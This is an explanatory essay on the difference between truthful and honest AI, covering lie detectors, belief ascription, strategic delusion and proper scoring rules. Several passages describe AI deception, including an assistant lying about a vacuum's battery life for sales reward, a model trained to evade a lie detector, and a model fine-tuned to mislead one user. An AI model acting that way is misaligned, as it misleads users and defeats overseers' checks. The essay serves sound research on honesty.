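# Training AI to be truthful instead of honest, to avoid needing access to its beliefs

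## What separates a truthful AI from an honest one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is truthful if what it asserts matches the world, and honest if what it asserts matches what it believes. For a well-informed speaker, both standards require the same assertions, which is probably why people seldom separate them in everyday talk. A speaker who is wrong about the facts, however, can meet one standard while failing the other.

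The distinction matters in practice for language models, the systems that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody can yet reliably find out what a model believes. Some researchers have therefore proposed training models to be truthful, which seems to require only checking what they say against the facts.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave the definitions on which much of this discussion rests. They relate three things: what a system states, what it believes, and what is true. For every statement S:

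- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S). If the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S). If the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S). If the system believes S, then S is true.

"True" has its ordinary meaning here, so "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A belief is whatever the system takes to be true, and the system's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim.

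A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. If it states S, it believes S because it is honest, and S is true because an undeluded system has only true beliefs. But a truthful system is not necessarily honest, since it could in principle assert truths it does not believe. Evans and colleagues still think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest.

In practice these are matters of degree, at least for truth. Hardly anyone makes many statements without an error, so Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods. They keep "honest" for complete honesty, which they think may be achievable. (A system that never states anything meets both standards trivially, so a developer also has to want answers out of it.)

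### One statement, four cases

Suppose a driver asks a navigation assistant about a river crossing, and it replies, "The bridge is open." Whether that reply is acceptable depends on whether the bridge is open, what the assistant believes, and whether the standard is truthfulness or honesty.

| The assistant believes the bridge is | The bridge is | What the reply is | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
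| open | open | a sincere truth | yes | yes |
| open | closed | an honest mistake | no | yes |
| closed | closed | a lie | no | no |
| closed | open | a lie that happens to be right | yes | no |

A lie, in this usage, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes. A lucky lie, which turns out to be true, can easily happen. Suppose the assistant believes the bridge is closed because it has yesterday's closure notice, but says the bridge is open because it earns a commission on the tolls, and the repair crew happened to finish overnight.

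The honest mistake and the ordinary lie violate a standard of truthfulness, while the ordinary lie and the lucky lie violate a standard of honesty. The two standards therefore give different results for the honest mistake and the lucky lie. In both of those rows, the assistant has a false belief about the bridge, which would violate a standard of undeludedness whatever the assistant said.

Honest mistakes have more than one source. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with a football referee who rules on offside from his linesmen's reports. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they are wrong, he is too, though nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he rules out a good goal. He also says what he believes,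 but his mistake comes from his false belief about the linesmen, even though he had all the information he needed.

The table also leaves out the speaker with no settled belief. Under the definition in *Truthful AI*, an assistant that flatly asserts a blind guess is not honest, because it does not believe what it states, but it has not lied either. Friedl and colleagues instead call an answer honest if it reports the value the speaker considers most probable. If an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the bridge is fully open, 35% that it is closed and 25% that one lane is open, its honest answer by their definition is "fully open", even though it thinks that answer is more likely false than true.

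*Truthful AI* defines an AI "lie" differently from how the word is used here, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The definition leaves out belief because many AI systems may have no clear beliefs, and because a false statement does the listener the same harm whether or not the speaker believes it. If training on toll revenue had shaped the assistant to call closed bridges open, its false replies would be "lies" under this definition even if it believed every one of them. The lucky lie in the last row would not be, because it is true.

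### Why a reward for honesty runs in a circle

Developers usually pre-train a language model and then fine-tune it. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. Fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that such ratings can reward qualities as different as concision, elegance and truthfulness.

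However, a rater can only reward differences they can detect. In the bridge example, they can reward truthfulness by checking the bridge. To reward honesty, they must reward the sincere truth and the honest mistake but neither lie, and checking the bridge is not enough to tell them which replies are which. They also need each reply labeled with what the model believed when it gave it. Friedl and colleagues include this limit in their formal model of training, where the reward can depend only on what the developers observe. If the developers cannot interpret the system, they cannot observe its beliefs, so the reward cannot depend on those beliefs directly.

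A lie detector for models would supply the missing label, and Evans and colleagues accept that enforcing honesty would require a way to tell honest systems from dishonest ones. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that researchers lack them. Labelling a model's statements this way requires knowing what the model believes, which is the knowledge the detector was supposed to make up for.

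The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve something. Plain lying is a simpler target, but switching to it does not remove the circularity, since a lie is also defined by what the speaker believes. One of their examples is a model that its developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may "know" that the answers are wrong, or the training may have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice asks.

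In another example, Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, was given a multiple-choice question about viruses. It was told that a correct answer would help the user create a bioweapon, and that it had to reply with a single letter. Gemma often picked a wrong letter and then, unasked, told the user that it had done so deliberately. A mechanical comparison of answers would classify this as lying. Smith and his co-authors think it more likely that the model was refusing within the required format.

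Researchers can sometimes tell that a model is being deceptive by reading the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. When that text states an intention to deceive, Smith and colleagues consider the label of deception generally unambiguous, and they were willing to rely on this for the models of 2025. But a detector tested only on such cases may detect the written statement of intent rather than the deception. Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by fine-tuning it on invented documents that present a claim as fact. The model sometimes doesn't adopt the belief, especially if it is implausible, and to check whether it did, researchers must again establish what the model believes.

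A working detector may still be possible. Smith and his co-authors acknowledge that one trained on easy cases might carry over to hard ones, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it has. The circularity makes a detector hard to check, and a developer who cannot check a detector has little reason to let it set the reward.

### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

Part of the difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what a belief is. On representational accounts, the assistant believes that the bridge is open if some state inside it represents the bridge as open. On dispositional accounts, it believes this if it is disposed to act as if the bridge is open, for example by routing cars over it, including it in travel times and answering "yes" when asked. Evans and colleagues do not firmly side with either account, but they expect a good method to ascribe beliefs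 that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Smith and colleagues put more weight on behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.

This kind of prediction relies on beliefs, desires and actions, and an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. If a dog wants food, its movements show where it thinks the food is. Researchers do not know which desires, if any, to assume for a language model. In a plain conversation, a model also only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, researchers have no other behavior to show which statement it believed. Systems that act, for example by writing and running code, provide more evidence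 of what they believe.

The obvious method is to ask. Smith and colleagues think that this often suffices, provided the answers stay consistent when the questioner rephrases. Hofweber and colleagues turn questioning into a measure of credence. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Add up the probabilities that it gives to all the ways of assenting, as(p), and to all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). The credence is then

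cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

A model that puts a probability of 0.6 on "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 on "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 on evasions has a credence of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 in p. The measure suits a model that answers as it believes, but Hofweber and his co-authors state that it fails for one that has learned to lie. A reward for honesty has to work on a model that has learned to lie.

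If a model is keeping up a lie, the questioner has to ask again in a setting without pressure to lie, and assume that the model's belief is the same in both settings. That assumption is usually safe with people but may not be with models, because a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and then found it very hard to get it to identify as Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that Gemini was just following an instruction and lean towards a real change of belief. If they are right, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it called itself Qwen, but a test that compared this answer with its usual one would have recorded a lie. However, their evidence is also behavioural, and a model that persistently pretended to be Qwen would look much the same.

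Researchers could avoid relying on the model's answers by reading its internal states. The common tool is a probe, a classifier trained to sort honest from deceptive examples by the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The labels are again a problem, and there may be no common signature of lying to find. In the easiest case, some internal feature is active whenever the model lies. At the other extreme, Smith and his co-authors imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored replies. Some replies might count as deceptive by outside criteria but have nothing in common inside the table. Real language models are not such tables, but the three researchers still expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms.

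Some philosophers doubt that "belief" is the right word for a model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world, but argue that this doesn't make them beliefs, since imagining is also representation. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake if she isn't one, but she is if she believes it. Beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas the states of a model fresh from pre-training are only supposed to help predict the next word, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. On this argument, a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, however much it seems to know.

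Fine-tuning can change that if developers reward a model for truthful answers. Being true then becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, and Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that those states may then be beliefs. They concede that human feedback may tie the states only to what the raters take to be true. If their conclusion is right, a model may need to be rewarded for truthfulness before it has the beliefs that a reward for honesty would have to track.

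### Other uses of the words

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models, uses the two terms differently and treats truthfulness as one component of honesty. By "truthful" Anthropic means that "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which is what *Truthful AI* calls honesty. Anthropic adds in the next sentence that Claude avoids stating falsehoods, but the definition depends on belief, so the honest mistake about the bridge counts as truthful under it. The word "sincerely" excludes what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views, such as a persuasive essay or a role that the user asked for.

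The reverse confusion also occurs, when a score for "honesty" measures accuracy. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) calls a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and admits to those it does not. Because what a model knows could not be observed directly, the paper approximates it by whether the model answers correctly. Its honesty score is the average of two shares. The first is the share of questions the model declines among those it got right neither before nor after the honesty training. The second is the share it does not decline among those it got right before the training. This method would treat a model that knew an answer and lied about it as one that did not know. Other tests, such as the MASK benchmark, are designed to detect lying, so interpreting an "honesty" score requires checking what the answers were compared with.

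## Why aim at truthfulness instead of honesty?

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, is largely about social norms, industry standards and perhaps laws governing what AI systems already in public use may tell people. They considered a rule against harmful falsehoods, but enforcing it would require tracing the damage through events well beyond the statement, and people who never noticed the deception would not complain. Enforcing a rule of honesty would require establishing what the system believed. They settled on truthfulness, which an investigator can check using only the statement and the facts.

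They give five arguments for choosing truthfulness over honesty. Not all of them apply to training, because a regulator has to deal with companies that may want to evade a rule, whereas a developer who rewards true answers presumably wants them.

### Checking a statement without knowing the speaker's mind

Suppose a chatbot on a retailer's website tells a customer that a cordless vacuum runs for forty minutes on one charge. An inspector can check the claim by charging the vacuum and timing it, without needing to know what the chatbot believes or whether it believes anything.

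Checking an AI's honesty requires a theory of what it believes. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans gives an example with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Suppose GPT-3 can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and that a layperson would answer "no". It is unclear whether GPT-3 then knows that the answer is yes, and an inspector would have to determine this before calling either reply honest.

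*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people can audit honesty. It asks that a system not produce outputs that are false or misleading according to its own probabilities. Auditors would reword a prompt in adversarial ways and test whether the model's expressed confidence matches its internal probabilities or follows the user's approval. If the assistant gives forty minutes a low probability when the question is neutral, but confidently promises forty to an eager buyer, this check should expose it. However, the check has the same weakness as the measure of credence that Hofweber and colleagues proposed. A model that has thoroughly learned to lie might pass because it gives the false answer a high probability however the auditor words the question.

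Developers may lack access to the facts as well as to an AI's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI weather reporter whose developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. The developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine because they don't know which answers are correct. So truthfulness is easier to check than honesty only when somebody can find out the facts.

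Evans and colleagues also worry that an honesty rule would encourage companies to build opaque systems. If a retailer is liable only when its assistant says something it does not believe, the retailer benefits when nobody can identify the assistant's beliefs. It can answer every complaint by pointing out that there is no good evidence the assistant believed anything about the battery. This is no defence under a truthfulness rule, because how long the battery lasts does not depend on what the assistant believes.

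A regulator could instead require a company to prove what its system believes before selling it. Hardly any company could do this with present methods, so the rule would amount to a ban. Truthfulness rules also have a weakness, because a system can evade them by being vague. If an assistant promises that a vacuum "keeps going as long as you do", timing the vacuum can't prove the claim false.

Training a model against a lie detector could teach it to evade the detector, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Suppose the developer penalises the model whenever the detector finds a lie in its activations. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by changing so that its beliefs are harder for the detector to read, and the penalty alone does not favour the first change over the second.

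Many AI products also combine several models. One might search the product pages, another draft a reply and a third shorten it, and the sentence that reaches the customer may not express what any of them believes. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson. Suppose the marketing department tells a spokeswoman that a vacuum runs for forty minutes, and she announces it, although the company's engineers have measured twenty. She is honest, so she would not break a rule that requires only sincerity. Such a rule would even give the company a reason to keep the engineers' measurement from her.

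People could ascribe beliefs to a whole network of models, as they do when they talk about what a company knew, but they would need to explain how the states of the parts add up to a belief of the whole. They don't yet have a settled account of belief for even one model. The problem is less pressing when a developer is training a single model and knows which model is answering, but it returns when the developer builds that model into a larger system.

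### The same harm, whatever the speaker believed

A customer who needs half an hour to vacuum their flat is equally badly off whether the assistant lied about the vacuum's battery life or was mistaken. Evans and colleagues think that a standard for AI should reflect this. Laws and norms against human lying often depend on an intention to deceive, a concept that is difficult to apply to an AI system. A falsehood from one widely used system could also reach millions of people. Falsehoods do indirect harm too, because people who cannot tell them from truths can only protect themselves by disbelieving both.

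This argument is convincing about a statement already made, but weaker about what the speaker will do next. A mistaken assistant will probably correct itself once it sees the engineers' test report, but a lying one may have read the report already, and can be expected to mislead customers again whenever it benefits from doing so. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, counts *Truthful AI* among the works that define AI deception without mental terms. Jones and Bergen see the appeal of such definitions, which avoid the need to decide whether a model has beliefs. But they warn that these definitions can blur the difference between haphazard falsehoods, such as the facts that models sometimes make up, and falsehoods that respond to rewards or instructions. They think the second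 kind may be more dangerous, and is certainly dangerous in different ways.

*Truthful AI* redefines a "lie" as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, which preserves much of this difference. Suppose the retailer's software writes a thousand pitches for the vacuum, shows each to a few shoppers and keeps the twenty that sell best. If long running times attract buyers, the surviving pitches will tend to promise long running times. Nobody has to intend this, and Evans and colleagues point out that the developers may not know it is happening. The false promises are still "lies" by their definition. If the assistant gets the vacuum's colour wrong because it mixed up two product pages, that is not a "lie", because nothing selected for the error.

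To apply this definition, an investigator has to find out how the retailer selected its pitches and how strongly sales influenced the selection. That can be difficult, and people may disagree about what counts as "strongly", but a company can at least hand over its training records. Jones and Bergen also avoid relying on belief. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true output when rewarded or instructed to do so, but produces deceptive output when deception is rewarded. Researchers can test for this by changing the incentive and checking whether the answer changes.

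Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, still use the ordinary definition, under which whether a model is lying depends on what it believes. A plain truth reward uses neither the ordinary definition nor the redefinition. It penalises the mistake about the colour and the false claim about the battery equally, unless the developer weights some falsehoods more heavily than others.

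### Strategic delusion

The argument most directly relevant to training is that if a developer enforces honesty but a system still benefits from stating a falsehood, the system can pass the honesty check by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call such systems strategically deluded.

Suppose the vacuum really runs for twenty minutes. The retailer trains its assistant with a reward of 10 points per sale, and 20% of customers buy if the assistant says twenty minutes, while 50% buy if it says forty. Suppose the retailer also has a perfect honesty detector, which nobody currently has, and subtracts 6 points whenever the assistant says something it does not believe. The table compares this with a truth check that subtracts 6 points whenever the assistant says something false. All the figures are invented, and each score is an average per customer.

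| The assistant believes | The assistant says | Points from sales | Score with the honesty check | Score with the truth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without a check, training favours the false claim, which scores 5 points, while the truth scores 2. Once the retailer adds the honesty check, an assistant that knows the real running time scores lower by lying, so it goes back to saying twenty minutes.

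Suppose a change to the assistant's weights makes it trust advertising copy over test reports, so it comes to believe the claim of forty minutes. It now makes the false claim sincerely, the detector finds no mismatch, and the score rises to 5. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, which here includes the false belief. The honesty check then penalises the true answer, because an assistant that believed forty minutes and said twenty would score −4. The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this, since the reward favours the false belief just as sales favoured the boastful pitches.

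With the truth check, the false claim scores −1 whatever the assistant believes, so believing it gains nothing.

A company could also produce the delusion on purpose, by giving the assistant the brochures and withholding the test reports. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, observes that developers have "extensive control over what AIs see and believe". The concern there is how an AI could tell that people are being honest with it, but the same control would let a retailer make its assistant sincerely wrong.

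This is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result, and other incentives favor accurate beliefs. False beliefs usually make a model perform worse. If the same assistant also handles returns and advises customers on spare batteries, believing the forty-minute claim will make it worse at those jobs, and a reward that covers them will discourage that belief. This protection is weaker if the system only sells, or if it can believe one thing while selling and another while handling returns. The second case is possible if prompts change what models believe, as Smith and colleagues suspect.

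Someone could repair the honesty rule by also requiring the assistant to have only true beliefs. To enforce this, an inspector would need to know both what the assistant believes and how long the battery lasts. But an inspector who knows how long the battery lasts can check the assistant's claim without knowing its beliefs.

The truth check depends just as heavily on the inspector being right. If the inspector's reference sheet wrongly lists forty minutes, training for truth rewards the assistant for making the false claim, and may lead the assistant to believe it too. A questioner raised a version of this worry in *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session about the paper. They feared that politicians and chief executives who liked the paper might increase the pressure on AI systems to believe false things, or to lie about what they believe, while people came to trust those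 systems more.

One author agreed that this was a real and harmful possibility, but hoped that officials who later took up the problem of AI falsehoods could consult people who had already studied the trade-offs. Another reply was that leaving the field alone might not be an option, since repeated deception by AI in new forms would probably lead to some kind of regulation anyway. The questioner came to endorse the project, though they expected rules inspired by the paper to be only slightly better than the ones that would otherwise appear. Mistaken or biased checkers remain a problem, but the exchange gives a reason to work on it before somebody else writes the rules.

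### Narrow and broad truthfulness

So far, "truthful" has meant only that a system avoids stating falsehoods, which Evans and colleagues call narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people, be forthcoming with relevant information, and be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely are true.

They chose the narrow standard, which suits their aim of judging what a system said rather than what followed from it. To decide whether a true sentence misled someone, an investigator has to know what that person already believed and what they inferred, which is much harder than checking whether the sentence is true. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, written while he was at OpenAI, Jacob Hilton argues that falsehoods an AI system could have recognised are a less ambiguous research target than carelessly causing harm or being unhelpful.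 He therefore suggests a numerical goal that, in ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims an assistant makes without hedging should be free of such falsehoods.

The narrow standard still allows the assistant to mislead people. The assistant can say that the vacuum ran for forty minutes in the manufacturer's test and leave out that the test used the lowest power setting. It can fail to mention a recall of the charger, or quote only the three good reviews out of thirty. It can also sound certain on thin evidence, as long as its guess is right. Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, most of these tricks would also pass an honesty check, because the assistant believes everything it says. They are therefore an objection to narrow standards in general, not a reason to return to honesty.

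A more serious worry is that a narrow rule, one that bans only false statements, might leave customers no better off. The assistant is still rewarded for sales, so training will favour whichever misleading truths sell best, and customers may be less wary because they have heard that the assistant is truthful. The outcome depends on how well misleading truths work compared with falsehoods. If falsehoods are easier to notice, banning them could even do harm, because people would trust the assistant more while it still misled them in ways that are harder to notice.

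In *AMA on Truthful AI*, one of the authors was generally sceptical of arguments that a problem should be left unfixed because fixing it would make people complacent. They thought it was usually better to fix the problem and then deal with the complacency. The authors also doubted that people would learn to distrust AI systems if nobody enforced any standard, because human charlatans keep devoted followers despite frequently saying false things. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the public to protect itself, but it does not show that a narrow rule would reduce deception overall.

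Customers can also ask follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues expect to extend the reach of a narrow standard. If the customer asks whether the vacuum runs for forty minutes at normal power, the assistant can no longer rely on the manufacturer's test and must say no or avoid the question. It may avoid the question because, as Evans notes, a truthful system can be vague or refuse to answer, and is most useful when it is also knowledgeable and candid. A customer who has never heard of power settings also won't think to ask about them.

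Some later work has moved towards the broad standard. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests that factual accuracy may be solved as models improve, and proposes testing them for other virtues, including calibration, clarity and resistance to flattering the user. In one proposed test, called "pedantic mode", a program would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to a model's answer, check each against sources, and penalise the model for wording that someone could read as false. The remark about the manufacturer's test would probably fail, because a careful reader might take it to describe normal use. Pedantic mode still compares statements with facts rather than with the model's beliefs, but somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable.

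Anthropic also asks Claude for more than literal truth. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's constitution under which Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, even with white lies, though it may keep its opinions to itself. A ban on active deception would cover deliberately misleading people by choosing which true statements to make. But such a ban brings back the need to know what Claude believes and is trying to do.

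### The place of honesty

Evans and colleagues object to enforcing *only* honesty, mainly because of the loopholes described above. They choose to start with truthfulness, and expect that more complex standards might eventually consider whether a system was honest, whether its falsehoods were motivated or random, and whether they did any damage.

In his call for proposals, Evans says he wants models to be both truthful and honest in the long term, though he thinks it reasonable for a project to work on only one. If an honest system says that the Earth is round, a listener can infer that it believes this and won't say the opposite later in the conversation. A record of true statements alone doesn't support that inference. In Evans's example, a system believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. Its quiz answers are true, but they are a poor guide to what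 it would say when it isn't being graded.

Other researchers have since worked on honesty directly. Wang and colleagues built a varied set of tests in which models lie, and compared methods for making the models honest and for detecting their lies. The best methods they studied included fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. Their ideal is a "truth serum" that would make any model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. This would not prevent honest mistakes, and their tests face the problem of labelling lies that Smith and colleagues described. Still, the results suggest that researchers can make progress on honesty before the theory of belief is settled. Evans has worked on both honesty and truthfulness. *Owain Evans*, a profile from MATS, a research programme in which he mentors, lists *How to Catch an AI Liar* among his earlier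 projects alongside TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

Another advantage of honesty as a research target is that it separates a model's sincerity from its knowledge. If two models are equally sincere, the better informed one will make fewer false statements and get more truth reward. A developer can therefore improve a truthfulness score by building a more knowledgeable model that is no more willing to say what it believes. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast may see this as a reason to prefer work on honesty.

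Hilton accepts much of this. He agrees that truthful models are commercially valuable and could therefore attract more investment in building larger ones. He doesn't consider this a major concern, but advises researchers to be particularly careful about what they publish and release. He also agrees that falsehoods often come from a lack of ability, so he would concentrate on those that an AI system should have been able to recognise, and tolerate some work on ability as long as it does not become the main focus. This makes evaluation harder, because someone has to judge what the system could have known, but it still does not require finding out what the system believes.

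## Can rewarding true answers bring out beliefs nobody can see?

The strongest theoretical argument for training on truth is that rewarding true answers may bring out a speaker's beliefs without the developer having to see them. If a speaker earns a reward only when its answer is true, and it wants to earn as much as possible, it should give the answer it considers most likely. To do this, it has to consult its own beliefs.

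### Why the likeliest answer pays best

Suppose a speaker earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If its credence in an answer a is c(a), it expects to earn 1 with probability c(a) and nothing otherwise:

expected reward of a = 1 × c(a) + 0 × (1 − c(a)) = c(a).

The expected reward of an answer is therefore the speaker's credence in it, so the answer with the highest credence has the highest expected reward. Friedl and colleagues call that answer honest. The navigation assistant has credences of 40%, 35% and 25% in its three possible answers about the bridge, so their expected rewards are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and it should give the first, "fully open".

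The size of the reward doesn't affect which answer is best. If a true answer earns R and a false one earns W, the expected reward is W + (R − W) × c(a), which rises with the credence c(a) as long as R is larger than W. A harsher penalty for falsehoods therefore leaves the best answer unchanged, though it may matter if the speaker can also decline to answer.

It matters that the speaker is rewarded *only* for truth. The retailer's assistant earned an average of 5 points for saying that the vacuum runs for forty minutes and 2 for saying twenty, and a 6-point penalty for falsehoods was enough to make it say twenty if it was certain that twenty was right. Suppose instead that it is 70% confident of twenty and 30% confident of forty. Its expected score is now 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8 for saying "forty" and 2 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.2 for saying "twenty", so it does better by saying what it thinks is probably false.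 The penalty would have to exceed 7.5 points to prevent this, and it would have to be larger still if the assistant's confidence in twenty were closer to 50%.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the argument with their football referee, whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each one he got right. His best policy is always to follow the linesmen. They mislead him about once in a hundred calls, and he then loses the reward even though he said what he believed. But he can't tell in advance which calls those will be, so the lost rewards give him no reason to say anything other than what he believes.

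Their other referee wrongly thinks that someone has bribed his linesmen, who are always right. He too has an incentive to be honest, because he expects to earn the most by saying what he believes. But the review keeps marking him wrong. He could earn more by learning to trust the linesmen, or by repeating their calls while still believing they were bribed. Repeating them would be dishonest, but it would earn full pay.

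The arithmetic leaves this out because it calculates expected reward from the speaker's own credences, whereas training depends on the reward the speaker actually gets. Evans's flat-Earth believer, which gives the expected answer in science quizzes, is in the same position as a referee who repeats calls he distrusts. So the argument works only if the speaker's beliefs are good enough that it can't get more reward by ignoring them.

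### Rewarding honest probabilities

A reward of 1 or 0 reveals only which answer the assistant considers most likely. An assistant that is 51% sure a bridge is open gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure. To learn how sure it is, a developer can ask for a probability and score that instead.

Some natural-looking scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose the assistant reports a probability q that the bridge is open, and scores q if it is open and 1 − q if it is closed. If the assistant's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives it an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives it 0.7. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against this kind of linear score, calling it intuitively appealing but improper.

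A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how researchers developed such rules in the 1970s to assess probabilistic forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. The best-known example is older. It is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and it penalises the squared distance between the report and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is (1 − q)² if the answer turns out to be yes and q² if it is no. A speaker whose real credence is p therefore has an expected loss of

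p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The speaker can't do anything about p(1 − p), which comes from its own uncertainty. The other term, (q − p)², is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only if q = p. For an assistant with a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open, the losses are:

| Reported probability | Loss if open | Loss if closed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
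| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Many other rules also work. Leonard Savage published a result in 1971 that describes all of them, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. If we treat the Brier loss as a negative score, the best expected score at each credence forms a curve that bends upwards, with a height of −0.21 at a credence of 0.7. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at that report, and the line's height at the speaker's real credence is the speaker's expected score. The line for a report of 0.9 has a height of −0.25 at 0.7. Since a curve that bends upwards everywhere lies above all such lines except where they touch it, any misreport lowers the expected score. Savage's result is that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a curve like this.

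In the same picture, a reward of 1 or 0 on a yes-or-no question has a curve made of two straight pieces that meet at 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share one line, so an assistant with a credence of 0.7 expects a reward of 0.7 whether it reports 0.7, 0.9 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class this reward as proper but not strictly proper. Reporting its actual credence gives the assistant the highest expected reward, but exaggerating that credence gives it the same expected reward.

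Scoring rules also assume a particular attitude to risk. An assistant that cared only about its worst possible loss would always report 0.5, however sure it was of the answer, because that guarantees a loss of no more than 0.25. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that using such a rule to find out a person's beliefs requires first knowing everything that shapes their attitude to uncertainty. This is less of a problem for a plain truth reward, which has only two possible values. A speaker that prefers the larger one should choose the answer most likely to earn it, however cautious the speaker is.

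Friedl and colleagues concentrate on plain answers because language models mostly make ordinary assertions instead of listing probabilities. They also mention that in 2014 the statistician Claudio Heinrich proved that no scoring rule can elicit the mode, the single most likely value. This seems to undermine their argument, because a reward of 1 or 0 appears to elicit the mode.

There is no contradiction, because Heinrich's proof is about continuous quantities, which can take any value on a scale, and not about answers from a list, such as "open" and "closed". Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, extend the proof to smooth distributions with a single peak, but also state that the reward of 1 or 0 does elicit the mode when the possible values are discrete. It is essentially the only rule that does. The formal model in Friedl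 and colleagues uses discrete variables, so Heinrich's result does not apply to it.

Continuous quantities are different because the chance of naming the exact value is zero, so the checker has to accept answers within some tolerance. Suppose an assistant has to say how many minutes it will be until a bridge reopens. It gives a 10% chance to a very narrow range around five minutes, and spreads the other 90% evenly between twenty and forty. Its distribution peaks at five minutes, but if the checker accepts any answer within five minutes of the truth, "five" has a 10% chance of earning the reward and "thirty" has 45%. A tolerance of half a minute would make "five" the better answer here, but a still narrower peak with less probability in it would bring the problem back. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) left open whether any rule could avoid this problem. The limitation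 is minor for a model that answers in words or rounded numbers. A developer can offer a list of ranges, though the honest answer then depends on how wide the ranges are. Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out more generally when payments can induce truthful answers to multiple-choice questions about uncertain events.

### When the honest answers are the true ones

So far, the best policy has been honest, but its answers have not always been true. A policy here is a complete rule for what to answer given what the agent observes. Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result about very capable agents. If an agent is in a position to guess the answer correctly, then beyond some level of capability its best guesses are always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

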